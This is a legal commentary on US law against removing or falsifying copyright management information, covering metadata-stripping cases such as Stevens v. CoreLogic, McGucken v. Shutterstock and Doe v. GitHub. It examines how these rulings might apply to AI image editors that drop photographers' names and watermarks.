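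She might try section 1201 instead, but it fits her case poorly. It protects technology that controls access to a work or restricts what people can do with it, and a name in the corner of a freely visible photograph does neither. A picture agency would have a more plausible, though still uncertain, argument that large lettering across the middle of a preview image limits how people can use the picture. Even then, a general-purpose AI editor has many other uses, so the agency would probably need evidence that the company had promoted its editor for removing such marks. Statutory damages are also lower, with a maximum of $2,500 for one act of circumvention, which is the minimum for one violation of section 1202.

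Congress made allowances for technical limits on keeping CMI, but only for broadcasters and cable systems. A television station that drops CMI from an analogue transmission is not liable if keeping it was technically infeasible or would have caused undue financial hardship, provided the station did not mean to aid infringement. For digital transmissions, the exemption depends partly on industry standards, and on whether sending the information would visibly degrade the signal. AI editing services have no such exemption. Bersh argues that courts should make a similar allowance for language models by limiting claims to outputs that exactly match the original. Extending that allowance to image editors seems harder to justify for text fields, which are easy to copy, than for an invisible watermark that the model destroys as it repaints the picture.

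### Other countries and proposals for reform

The European Union implemented Article 12 in Article 7 of its 2001 directive on copyright in the information society, and the United Kingdom did so in 2003 in section 296ZG of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Both forbid knowingly removing or altering the information, or later distributing the work, when the person knows or has reason to know that this will aid or conceal infringement. Like the treaty, both are limited to "electronic" information, so a printed credit like Murphy's would probably fall outside them, while text fields in a photograph are clearly covered. Neither provision covers false information. UK authors can turn to their moral rights, which are personal and separate from ownership of the copyright. A photographer has a right to be named as the author once she has asserted it, with exceptions that include pictures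 made for newspapers and magazines. She can also object if someone falsely names her as the author of another person's work.

American law gives authors a right to be named only for a narrow class of artworks, which is partly why section 1202 matters so much to photographers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors, Attribution, and Integrity* (April 2019) examined this gap and concluded that existing federal and state laws give important protection but could be improved. It offered Congress the option of adding a section 1202A, which would let authors sue anyone who knowingly removed or altered CMI to conceal who the author was, without having to prove a link to infringement. This would help a photographer against a user who deliberately erased her name, even if the user had a licence to publish the picture. It would do little about an AI editor that drops the name as a side effect, because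 nobody intends to conceal anything.

In December 2020 Senator Thom Tillis circulated a discussion draft of a Digital Copyright Act that would have eased the knowledge requirement in section 1202, but it did not become law. The COPIED Act, which senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would instead create a separate ban on tampering with machine-readable information about the origin and history of digital content. That information could include marks that identify only an AI tool, which section 1202 probably does not cover. Section 1202 has hardly changed since 1998, with a one-word correction in 1999. An online copy of the U.S. Code's *Integrity of copyright management information*, last checked for updates on 21 August 2026, still has the original ban on false CMI and the original opening of the ban on removal.

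## Knowledge and intent: rulings on software that strips or replaces marks automatically

Congress has left section 1202 almost unchanged, so judges have had to decide what a company must know to be liable when its software removes a photographer's name. The most informative rulings came after both sides had gathered evidence, and most of them granted summary judgment to the defendant. A judge can grant summary judgment, without a trial, when no reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence collected. A photographer opposing the motion does not have to prove that the company had the required knowledge, but she has to point to specific facts that would let a jury find that it did. If she loses, her evidence was too thin, and another photographer with better evidence about the same software could still win.

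The programs in these cases shrank photographs of houses, converted hotel pictures, moved an archive between databases and prepared stock photographs for sale. None used generative AI, but like an AI editor that discards text fields, they treated every picture the same way, regardless of who had taken it.

### Photographs of houses and hotels

Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photographed houses for estate agents, who uploaded the pictures to shared databases of homes for sale. CoreLogic supplied the software. According to *Stevens v. Corelogic, Inc* (2018), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, the software made a smaller copy of each upload so that web pages would load faster, then deleted the original. It used ready-made code libraries that could not read or write EXIF data, the details a camera records in an image file. EXIF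 and IPTC fields can both hold the photographer's name, and the photographers complained that the smaller copies had lost it. They did not claim that the software altered visible marks.

The photographers sued CoreLogic in May 2014. Within a few months the company had changed its code to copy the EXIF data into the smaller pictures, though installing the new version everywhere took several more months. The photographers said the software still dropped the IPTC fields. Companies that run AI editors could probably make a similar fix about as quickly.

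The photographers argued that a missing name makes a stolen picture harder to find, so CoreLogic must have known that it was helping infringers. The judges replied that removing CMI always has this effect, so under the photographers' argument, every plaintiff who proved a removal would also prove the second mental element, the one about infringement. They instead required "an affirmative showing" that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, the probable effect of its actions, a passage that another appeals court later adopted. Infringement had to be "likely, albeit not certain". A plaintiff could make that showing through a past "pattern of conduct" or a "modus operandi", an established way of working.

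American Photographic Artists, a photographers' trade body, and Digital Justice Foundation, a digital-rights group, point out in a brief (2019) that the idea of a pattern came from a criminal case about sex trafficking. A man had lived off one woman's earnings, and the court held that a jury could infer that he knew he would treat other women the same way. For photographs, the equivalent might be evidence that owners regularly caught infringers by tracking metadata and that the software company knew this.

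CDAS's *Curb Appeal*, a law firm's commentary, notes that Stevens and Vandel had never used metadata to prevent or detect infringement. The trial judge's *Order Granting Defendant Motion For Summary Judgment* (2016) records that the databases generally required agents to declare that they had obtained the rights to the pictures, which gave CoreLogic some reason to assume that people were using them lawfully.

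The Ninth Circuit first required the defendant to have been "aware" of the probable effect. It then amended its opinion to add "or had reasonable grounds to be aware", in line with the statute's lower standard for civil cases. Some commentary, including The IP Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Rejects General Possibility of Infringement Theory* (2018), still has the stricter wording, which overstates what a photographer has to prove.

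Unlike Stevens and Vandel, the hotel photographer Victor Elias put his name, a copyright notice and contact details in each file's text fields, and he searched the internet for his name to find copies. He licensed pictures to the hotel groups Starwood and Wyndham. Ice Portal, which later became part of Shiji, passed hotel pictures on to travel sites such as Expedia. Its software converted each file to JPEG in several standard sizes, which sometimes erased the text fields. The software processed more than 9,400 pictures for the two groups, including 220 by Elias.

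In September 2016 Elias found unauthorised copies of his photographs, without his embedded credit, on websites unconnected to the hotels or travel agents. He sued the company that had processed the pictures, not the websites. In *Victor Elias Photography, LLC v. Ice Portal, Inc* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, agreed with the Ninth Circuit's test and upheld summary judgment against him. The judges stressed the word "will" in the statute, which does not forbid removals that only "may" or "might" help an infringer.

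Elias's main evidence was an arbitration that a competitor, Leonardo, brought in 2016, accusing Ice Portal of copying pictures from Leonardo's database without permission and stripping out the metadata. The arbitrators dismissed that claim, but Elias argued that it had put the company on notice. The judges called this "a tempting inference" and rejected it. They reasoned that the company had learned at most that its software removed some text fields, which were not the ones Elias used. In their view, it had not learned from the arbitration that copyright owners routinely rely on embedded names to police infringement, or that infringers prefer pictures from travel sites because the names have already been removed. The judges added that earlier litigation could give a defendant the necessary knowledge in another case.

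His searches for his own name did not help his case, because there was no evidence that Ice Portal knew owners searched this way. The copies he had found did not help either, because he admitted that he didn't know where the websites had got them. They might have come from the hotels' own sites, where his text fields were intact, and the infringers could have removed the fields themselves or taken screenshots, which never preserve them. The judges required "some identifiable connection" between the company's actions and infringement, or at least the likelihood of infringement.

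Elias might have lost even with stronger evidence on this point. His licences let the hotels use the pictures in any format and did not restrict what they did with the metadata, so the company could have argued that it had authority to remove the metadata. The Eleventh Circuit did not need to decide whether it had that authority.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Stevens's case in February 2019 and Elias's in January 2023, as JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines to review dismissal of copyright metadata removal lawsuit* (2023) reported. These refusals do not endorse the lower courts' rulings, so judges outside the two circuits can still read the statute differently.

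### Getty as the defendant

*Zuma Press, Inc. v. Getty Images (US), Inc.* (2018), decided in the Southern District of New York, concerned 47,048 images. Zuma Press, an agency that represents photographers, sued with several photographers and two other agencies after Getty Images offered thousands of photographs for sale in 2016 credited to a man who had not taken them. The licensing company Corbis had paid Zuma 40% of the royalties on its pictures and paid a smaller agency, NewSport, 50%. In 2011 Zuma hired NewSport's president, Les Walker, and began sending its own pictures through NewSport's account to earn the higher rate. Corbis's records therefore listed NewSport in the credit field, and Zuma's name appeared only in the caption, a free-text field. When Zuma later asked for the pictures back, Walker did not agree, and Corbis would not move them without NewSport's written consent.

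In 2016 Getty gained the right to distribute Corbis's collection in the United States, signed a contract with Walker, and moved the NewSport pictures to its own database. Engineers from the two companies had written scripts to transfer more than seven million Corbis images. The scripts sorted pictures by their credit data and ignored the captions, because the engineers assumed nobody put copyright information there. The scripts then added the line "Photo by Les Walker/Corbis via Getty Images". Getty also displayed its watermark over the pictures on its website.

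The scripts had not deleted Zuma's own credit, so a caption could carry two contradictory credits, sometimes with question marks where the copyright symbol had been. Judge Alvin Hellerstein treated this as a sign of a mistake, since a company trying to hide Zuma's ownership would hardly have left Zuma's name in the caption. Getty's response also helped its case. Zuma wrote to complain on 4 May 2016, and the next day Getty took down 26,000 images whose captions mentioned Zuma. It found and removed more later that month. The pictures had earned less than $100 in total.

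The judge ruled against Zuma for two reasons. First, Zuma had mixed its pictures into NewSport's, and the doctrine of equitable estoppel bars people from suing over a mistake that their own conduct led the other side to make. Second, he found that Getty lacked the state of mind section 1202 requires, because it reasonably assumed it had the rights when it ran an automated process.

The judge's reasoning on the second point is weaker than the result suggests. He quoted the removal provision without its "reasonable grounds to know" wording, then looked for evidence that Getty had intended to aid infringement, which is the test for false information. The mistake probably did not matter here, because he also found that Getty could not reasonably have been expected to know whose pictures they were. But a photographer suing over a less excusable mix-up could argue that the ruling gives little guidance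 on the lower standard.

Mealey's (2019), a legal news service, reported that the judge reconsidered the infringement half of his decision in January 2019. He later ruled for Getty again after it argued that its use of the pictures was authorised. The Digital Media Licensing Association's *Metadata Field Changes Via Image Migration Does Not Violate Copyright Act* (2021) reports that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court covering New York, upheld Getty's victory in March 2021. According to a press profile hosted by Getty's law firm, Weil, Getty could have faced $3 billion in statutory damages.

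### Shutterstock's treatment of every upload

The fullest ruling on a company that both removes a photographer's marks and adds its own is the Second Circuit's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* (10 February 2026). Shutterstock runs an online marketplace with more than 424 million images and adds about 200,000 a day. Most come from contributors who accept its terms and receive a share of the licence fees. Three contributors uploaded 337 photographs by Elliot McGucken, a professional photographer, without his knowledge. Shutterstock licensed 165 of them to customers and earned $2,131.60, which it shared with the three uploaders.

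Each upload went through the same steps:

- Software deleted all the metadata in the file.
- The contributor supplied a new title, description and keywords.
- A reviewer looked at the picture, typically for 10 to 20 seconds, and could reject it for poor focus, a visible watermark or other faults.
- Software made thumbnail copies and put Shutterstock's watermark on the picture for display.

Any name McGucken had put in a file was therefore removed before an employee looked at the picture, and Shutterstock's name was added before customers saw it.

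McGucken's lawyer first complained about one photograph on 30 December 2020. Shutterstock asked for a formal takedown notice, received it on 15 January 2021 and removed the picture four days later. In February 2022 McGucken sued over that picture and 324 others, and he later added 12 more. Shutterstock then closed the three contributors' accounts. McGucken made a false-information claim about the watermark and a removal claim about the metadata of some of the photographs. He lost both on summary judgment, and the Second Circuit affirmed.

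Shutterstock relied on an employee's sworn statement that it puts its watermark on every image to prevent unlicensed use. According to the employee, the watermark identifies Shutterstock as the source or distributor and does not indicate who took the picture or owns it. McGucken had no evidence that Shutterstock knew the watermark was false CMI or had added it to conceal infringement.

Because the claim failed on knowledge and intent, the judges left open, in a footnote, the more basic question of whether a watermark that a company puts on users' images before marketing them to others could ever be false CMI. There are arguments both ways. Buyers of stock pictures are used to seeing an agency's name across a preview and probably take it as the seller's name. But the statute's definition covers the owner's name and the terms of use, and a customer might well think that a company selling licences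 under its own name controls the rights. A photographer would have a better argument if a survey showed that customers read the mark this way, though she would still have to prove what the company knew and intended.

Shutterstock conceded that it knew its system removed CMI from the metadata of every image. It said it did so mainly to avoid computer viruses and the spread of personal information. McGucken did not refute this, and the judges found nothing in the record to suggest that Shutterstock knew the information had been removed without his consent. This finding is easier to understand in a marketplace where contributors present pictures as theirs to license, since an owner who uploads her own work can accept the loss of its metadata. The judges also found no evidence that the company had reasonable grounds to know that the removal would aid or conceal infringement.

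McGucken objected that it was unfair to make him prove what only Shutterstock could know. He relied on *Friedman v. Live Nation*, a Ninth Circuit decision that did not require a photographer to show in detail how a company got his pictures. The Second Circuit replied that, under *Friedman*, a defendant can meet its burden on summary judgment by giving some explanation for what it did, which the photographer must then answer with evidence. McGucken might have asked for internal documents showing that Shutterstock had considered keeping creators' names and why it decided against it, or called an engineer to testify that a company can screen out viruses and home addresses without deleting the names. Names are personal information too, but photographers put them in image files so that strangers can find the photographer.

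Statutory damages are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so with one violation for each of the 337 photographs, the award would have ranged from $842,500 to $8,425,000. Even the minimum is about 395 times what the pictures earned. This range fits the watermark claim best, because the removal claim covered fewer photographs. If a court counted only the 165 pictures that customers licensed, the range would be $412,500 to $4,125,000.

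The judges sent McGucken's infringement claims back to the trial court because it was still unresolved whether Shutterstock qualifies for a legal protection for online services that host users' material.

### A journalist who changed one credit

When the Second Circuit rejected McGucken's removal claim, it cited Getty's victory over Zuma as a similar case and its own 2020 decision in *Mango v. Buzzfeed, Inc* as a contrast. Gregory Mango won that case over a single picture, of a man at the centre of a discrimination lawsuit against New York City. The *New York Post* had printed the picture with Mango's name beneath it. Almost three months later, the BuzzFeed journalist Michael Hayes downloaded it from the *Post*'s website and published it, crediting the man's law firm instead of Mango.

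BuzzFeed admitted infringement before trial, so the judge only had to decide whether it had also violated section 1202. Hayes testified that one of the lawyers had advised him to use the picture. The lawyer did not remember this and found it hard to imagine giving permission she had no right to give. The judge did not believe Hayes, who had written more than 1,000 illustrated articles for BuzzFeed and normally credited photographers. The judge awarded Mango $3,750 for the infringement, $5,000 for the altered credit, and more than $65,000 in lawyers' fees.

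BuzzFeed appealed, citing the Stevens decision to argue that nobody had shown it knew its conduct would lead other people to infringe in future. The Second Circuit held that the statute refers to "an infringement" without saying whose or when, so a defendant who knows that a false credit will hide its own infringement meets the test. Hayes should have known that crediting the law firm would suggest that BuzzFeed had permission. The judges saw no conflict with Stevens, because the photographers in that case had not accused CoreLogic itself of infringing and had to rely on what strangers might do with their pictures.

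A photographer can therefore prove the second mental element through the defendant's own infringement or the likely infringement of others. The first way was open to McGucken, who accused Shutterstock of infringing, but it requires a company to know, or have reason to know, of an infringement to hide. Hayes knew that he was using a photograph from another publication's website and whose name he had left out. Nobody at Shutterstock had comparable knowledge of McGucken's pictures when the software deleted their metadata.

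### Deliberate removal and fair use

Section 1202 also requires that the removal be connected to an infringement, even when a company strips CMI for its own purposes. The novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for copying their books to train Llama, its family of language models. They alleged that Meta had removed CMI so that Llama would be less likely to reproduce it and reveal what Meta had trained it on. Shutterstock's explanation, by contrast, was about viruses and personal data. In March 2025 the claim against Meta survived a motion to dismiss, an early test of whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim.

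The claim over Meta's removal of copyright management information (CMI) failed three months later. In the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment because he had already held, on the evidence before him, that its copying was fair use. By statute, fair use is not infringement, so removing the CMI could not have facilitated or concealed any infringement. He thought it made no sense for Congress to excuse a copier from infringement liability and then punish the same copier for deleting some "boilerplate", particularly as wilful removal for profit can be a crime. He rejected the 2015 New Jersey ruling that a defendant whose own use is fair can still be liable.

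The authors had also accused Meta of passing their books to other computers through a file-sharing network, which might not be fair use. The judge answered that even if Llama had reproduced CMI, the output would have revealed only that Meta trained it on the books, so removing the CMI did not conceal the file-sharing.

The claim failed on fair use grounds, so the judge never had to decide why Meta had removed the information. His reasoning would protect an AI editor only for edits that are fair use. A critic who tidies up the harbour photograph to discuss it might qualify, while a shop that brightens the picture and sells prints almost certainly would not. One company's software may handle both requests, so a ruling about one edit settles little about others.

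### An AI editor whose maker has been warned

In the cases about automatic software, defendants have avoided liability when the software treated all images the same way for a reason unrelated to infringement. In the one case the photographer won, the defendant's knowledge about a particular image supported liability. No court has made automation a complete defence, and the defendants who won also had other facts in their favour. Elias could not trace his copies, Zuma had caused the confusion itself, and McGucken did not answer Shutterstock's explanation. A California court has considered Stability AI's intent when its model produces distorted Getty watermarks, but that is a separate question from Getty's intent in adding a wrong name.

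Suppose the harbour photographer writes to the company behind an AI editor that its software drops creators' names from the files it returns. The company can no longer claim ignorance of what its software does, which makes it harder to call the removal an accident. But Shutterstock admitted to the same knowledge and won, and Ice Portal won after an arbitration about its own software. Her letter alone would probably not be enough, because she tells the company about the loss of names but not about any infringement.

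In a better letter, she would supply the facts that the Eleventh Circuit found missing. She could show that photographers find stolen pictures by searching for their own names, and attach examples of edited pictures that shops were selling without a licence. Elias could not show where the copies on other websites had come from. An AI editor may be more exposed than Ice Portal was, because the mark it adds to its output could link a pirated copy to the company whose tool had processed it. She would still need evidence that the missing name had made the infringement easier to commit or harder to detect.

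The company would answer, as CoreLogic and Ice Portal did, that an infringer can delete text fields without any help. This argument is good for text fields but weaker for the photographer's invisible watermark, which an AI edit may destroy and a simple change of format usually does not. Her claim is still difficult because the company may be unable to detect the watermark and so may not know that it has destroyed one. Her claim would be stronger if the company's own engineers had measured how often edits erase common watermarks, and if the company also knew that photographers used them to trace copies.

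Her strongest letter would point the company to one edited copy of the harbour photograph in its public gallery and show that the user had no permission and that her name is gone. The company would then know almost everything Hayes knew. Getty took its pictures down the day after Zuma complained, and Shutterstock took four days. A company that left the picture up for months would have trouble presenting itself as an innocent operator of an automatic system, at least for that picture, though the letter would not affect its position on millions of others.

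None of these rulings addressed a problem raised by editing software that supports Content Credentials. The software reads the old credential before making a new one, so the company may have a record that the uploaded file named an author. At Shutterstock, the metadata was gone before any employee saw it. Courts may or may not treat the record of an automatic check as something the company knows. If they do, a company that reads credentials carefully could face more legal risk than one that ignores them.

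The company would also need a reason for dropping the names. The way image models work explains why the software sets the text fields aside, but not why nobody wrote code to put them back. Privacy would hardly explain the loss of a copyright notice. A weak explanation would not prove the photographer's case, since she must still show that the company knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, how the removal would affect infringement. But she could challenge the explanation, which McGucken did not do.

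### The complaint that the rule rewards indifference

Photographers object that under these rulings a company is safest if it strips metadata from every picture and never looks at what it deleted. American Photographic Artists and Digital Justice Foundation made this argument when they urged the Supreme Court to take the Stevens case. They argued that a company that removes metadata from thousands of photographs and distributes them online obviously has reason to know that some people will copy them. They warned that requiring a "pattern of conduct" would give infringers a "free pass" on their first few violations. They also argued that photographers can't realistically be expected to prove how others use their metadata, since most lack the time to police it.

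The composer Maria Schneider made a similar complaint about YouTube. TorrentFreak's *Metadata Ruling Gives YouTube a Timely Boost in Content ID Lawsuit* quotes her prediction that YouTube would keep stripping metadata from "literally billions of files" until a court ruled on the issue. The complaint is stronger in Shutterstock's case because its software deletes the one piece of information that might have shown a reviewer that the uploader was not the photographer. Shutterstock's lack of knowledge about McGucken's pictures was therefore partly a result of how it designed its process.

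Congress required two mental elements, and the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that if removing a name always gave a company reason to expect infringement, the second element would add nothing to the first. The court also made clear that this requirement does not exempt companies from liability. A pattern of conduct is only one way to prove knowledge, and a photographer does not have to show that any particular infringement has already happened.

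There is also a practical argument for requiring more than removal. Suppose one in a thousand of the 200,000 images Shutterstock adds each day came from someone without the rights and carried the true owner's name. If removal alone were enough for liability, the company would commit 200 violations a day, worth at least $500,000 in statutory damages, even if it took down each picture as soon as the owner complained. Photographers can also still sue for the infringement itself, as McGucken is doing.

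This answer seems right about the wording of the law, but it does not fully address the complaint. In civil cases Congress chose the standard "reasonable grounds to know", which should cover a company that sees warning signs and decides not to investigate. So far photographers have had little success showing judges what those signs are. An individual with 220 hotel pictures can rarely afford the research, but a trade body could do it once, by tracing a sample of pirated pictures back to the tools that processed them and counting how many had lost their owners' names in the process. If it sent the results to every company that offers an AI editor, those companies would find it harder to argue, as Ice Portal did, that they had no reason to expect infringement.

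## Whether an AI output "removes" a mark: Doe v. GitHub and the image cases

A company's knowledge matters only if someone has removed or altered the photographer's information. In the older cases, there was rarely much doubt that this had happened. Shutterstock admitted that its software deleted the metadata from every upload, so the judges could turn directly to what the company knew. Generative models are harder to fit into the statute because they make each output new. If a picture comes out without the photographer's name, she may believe the tool removed it, while the company may answer that the new picture never included it.

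The leading ruling on whether an AI output "removes" a mark is *Doe v. GitHub*, a case about computer code that the Ninth Circuit decided on 16 September 2026. As in most AI cases on this question, the court ruled on a motion to dismiss, before anyone had examined the software or questioned an engineer under oath. The ruling therefore settles only what a plaintiff must claim, at least in that circuit.

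### The identicality requirement

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest host of open-source software, which is software whose authors publish the code. Judge Eric Miller (2026) explained in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* that many authors license others to reuse their code, commonly on the condition that every copy includes the author's name and copyright notice. GitHub and OpenAI developed Copilot, an AI tool trained on billions of lines of public code that suggests code in response to a programmer's prompts. In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the notices.

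Judge Jon Tigar of the Northern District of California dismissed the removal claims in January 2024 because he read the statute as requiring an identical copy of the original work. The programmers' own complaint probably weakened their case. His order in *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024) quotes their allegation that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but "even more often" a modification, such as a near-identical copy with "semantically insignificant variations". Renaming a variable, for example, changes the text but not what the program does.

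The programmers revised the complaint, but the court dismissed their DMCA claims again in mid-2024. *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright suits, reported that the revised complaint also failed to plausibly allege identical copies. The programmers' claims for breach of the open-source licences survived.

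Sinatra (2024), in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, describes the requirement as a rule that the work said to have lost its CMI must be identical to the original. The rule makes some sense, because an exact copy without the original's notice must have lost it at some point, while a work that differs may be a new one whose maker never added a notice.

Taken literally, though, the rule would excuse much of what happens to pictures online, because saving a JPEG at a lower quality changes many pixel values. CoreLogic's software also made smaller copies, and the Ninth Circuit did not treat that difference as a reason to reject the photographers' claim in 2018.

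The requirement soon spread to image models. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists sued Stability AI and other companies over image generators trained on their work. The National Law Review reported that the court adopted Judge Tigar's rule in 2024 and dismissed the artists' removal claims. An image generator trained on an enormous number of pictures seldom reproduces any one exactly, so an artist who could point only to its outputs had little chance of meeting the standard.

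The artists then dropped all their DMCA claims, but they could have asked the judge to reconsider if the Ninth Circuit had reversed the GitHub ruling. The Ninth Circuit affirmed it, so they have probably lost that chance.

Other trial courts had reached different results on similar questions. In September 2024 Judge Tigar allowed the programmers to appeal before the rest of the case finished. Sinatra noted that this was one of the first AI questions a trial judge had sent to an appeals court this way.

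### The arguments on appeal

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* gives the question on appeal as whether the provisions on removing CMI and on distributing works without it impose an identicality requirement. The programmers argued from the statute's text, context and purpose that they do not. Their textual argument is strong because the word "identical" does not appear in section 1202(b). An identicality requirement would also be easy to exploit, because an infringer could delete the notice, change one line and avoid liability under these provisions.

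The Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and an international association of scientific publishers filed a brief supporting the programmers. Their members stood to lose a lot under a rule limited to exact copies, because AI models can reproduce a passage with small changes.

The companies offered little defence of the word "identical", calling it a straw man, and argued that section 1202(b) requires someone to have actually removed or altered CMI on an existing work. The programmers replied in their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) that the companies had in effect conceded the identicality point, and that the complaint did allege removal from an existing work. By the time of the hearing, the two sides were arguing less about how closely Copilot's output matched the original and more about what had happened to the notice.

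Authors Alliance (2025), a group that represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, proposed the most useful distinction for photographs. It argued that the section covers the removal of CMI during unlawful copying or distribution of exact copies or large excerpts, but not the creation of a new adaptation. In the group's view, the adapter hasn't removed anything from a copy and has no duty to add the original author's CMI to the adaptation.

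The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy, also backed the companies (EFF and Public Knowledge, 2025). EFF argued that because the DMCA had not created a general right of attribution, the courts should not create one.

Two technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), focused on the consequences. According to CCIA's (2025) summary of their joint brief, they warned that people who make memes or alter images may remove CMI and face legal risk, and that AI services answer hundreds of millions of queries a day. The warning about memes also helps photographers, because the groups treated altering an existing image as something that can remove CMI, and AI editors alter existing images.

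### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The judges heard the case in San Francisco on 11 February 2026. According to Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear*, they asked how likely AI models are to infringe copyright. That likelihood matters for standing, the rule that federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a real injury or face a serious risk of one.

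The judges held that the programmers met that test because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. The programmers alleged that Copilot would sometimes reproduce the code it had learned from, that this was becoming more common as the model grew, and that it had already produced "essentially verbatim" copies of some of their own code. They had added examples of their own code to the complaint after Judge Tigar found that they lacked standing to claim money.

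The plaintiffs still lost, because the judges held that the complaint did not describe a removal. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by its head of intellectual property policy, quotes the central passage, which requires plaintiffs to allege that defendants "removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works". Alleging that "a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI" is not enough without facts showing that someone removed or altered it. In the judges' view, Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices.

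Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, quotes the judges' reasoning that "One who creates a new work and fails to include CMI" has not removed or altered anything. The judges also refused to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims" into DMCA claims. Their concern is understandable, because almost every unauthorised imitation omits the original author's name. If each omission counted as a removal, many ordinary infringers would also face the DMCA's statutory damages, provided the plaintiff could prove the mental elements.

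The Ninth Circuit's test differs from identicality, though it gave the same result. Judge Tigar had compared the output with the original, while the Ninth Circuit asked whether the defendant had taken CMI off an existing copy. The programmers had alleged nearly word-for-word copying and their claim still failed, so a close match between output and original can't establish a removal by itself.

CCIA reports that the judges did not exempt substantially similar works from section 1202, and accepted that similarity can be circumstantial evidence of removal. If a program appears under a new name and its comments contain the original author's private jokes and spelling mistakes but not the copyright notice, a jury could reasonably infer that someone started from the author's file and deleted the notice, even if no witness saw it happen.

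The programmers also argued that the companies had stripped the notices from code while preparing it for training, which the court called an "input" theory. The judges declined to consider it because the programmers had forfeited it by not raising it properly in time. Vaughan-Nichols quotes the court as saying that the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* likewise reports that the programmers had not given the court enough notice of the theory. Another plaintiff can therefore still bring such a claim in the Ninth Circuit.

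EFF welcomed the decision the same day, calling it a big win for internet users and programmers (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). Open-source groups were less happy but pointed to its limits. Duane O'Brien, who runs the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that the judges had not decided whether the companies honoured the licences, a claim still before the trial court. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports open-source projects, said it was "very easy to overread this decision".

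Sandler's caution seems right, particularly for pictures. The judges considered a tool that writes text in response to a request, and the complaint did not trace any particular marked copy through the tool.

### Suits about training

Plaintiffs who use the input theory can identify a removal more easily, because a company that collects photographs for training starts with files, many of which contain a name and a notice. If its software saves the pictures without the text fields, the photographer can point to an existing copy and to the step that stripped it. She still has to connect the removal to an infringement. In *Kadrey*, where Meta had allegedly stripped CMI from books, the Northern District of California rejected the claim because the copying was fair use.

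The existing copy may also be inside the model. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) considers when a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as a copy of a work. Researchers have extracted near-verbatim text of works from some models, which is evidence that the weights hold those works in some form. But the weights store statistical relationships, and the same prompt may produce the work one time and something else the next. Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current law will most likely find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, though they find that answer unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI cases, including *Andersen*, though he was not working for any clients as of July 2026.

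If courts took that approach to image models, an artist might argue that the model contains a copy of her signed picture and that the company's tool delivers it without the signature. This would answer the objection that the output is new, which the Ninth Circuit accepted for Copilot even where the code was almost verbatim. Few artists could use the argument, though, because most pictures are probably hard to extract.

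Music publishers led by Concord have sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over song lyrics, and their suit includes a DMCA claim. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), an item on a site that tracks AI copyright suits, reports that Anthropic brought the *GitHub* opinion to the judge's attention the day after it came out. Both sides had asked for summary judgment, with a hearing date of 21 October 2026, and the publishers wanted a finding that Anthropic had infringed 499 lyrics in training and in Claude's answers. We may learn more from this case than from *GitHub* about how removal happens, because the parties have gathered evidence.

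How much *GitHub* helps Anthropic depends on which copies the publishers rely on. The holding on outputs is directly against them if they complain that Claude recites lyrics without naming the songwriters. If they can show that Anthropic deleted notices from existing web pages while preparing the training text, the Ninth Circuit has left the question open.

Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* describes a similar claim, a proposed class action in which a Los Angeles 3D artist alleges that Meta removed CMI from art it used to train AI. A California federal judge dismissed the suit in August 2026, a few weeks before the Ninth Circuit ruled, but gave the artist a chance to correct the complaint. Such a dismissal is weak evidence about the merits, since a plaintiff can often fix the problem by adding facts.

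New York judges have split on whether CMI removal claims against OpenAI can proceed. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed allegations that OpenAI had intentionally removed CMI to survive a motion to dismiss. Another New York judge had already dismissed the news site Raw Story's removal suit against OpenAI because the site had not shown a concrete injury. Raw Story appealed, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that the Second Circuit had set argument on standing for CMI claims for 18 March 2026.

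Standing is a particular problem for training claims. If a company deletes a photographer's name from its private copy of her picture and no one outside the company sees the result, it is hard to say how she has been injured. The programmers got past this point in the Ninth Circuit because they alleged that Copilot was likely to give their code to other people. The harbour photographer should have less trouble if someone posts the edited picture without her name where the public can see it. She might struggle if the user only brightened the picture and kept it on his own computer.

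### Why an edit differs from a prompt

The Ninth Circuit was not considering an image editor, so applying its test to the harbour photograph is an inference, and another court could disagree. An AI image editor differs from Copilot mainly in what it receives. According to the programmers, Copilot wrote code from patterns it had learned, in response to a prompt. An AI editor starts with an uploaded picture, and the photographer's file carries her name, text fields, Content Credential and invisible watermark.

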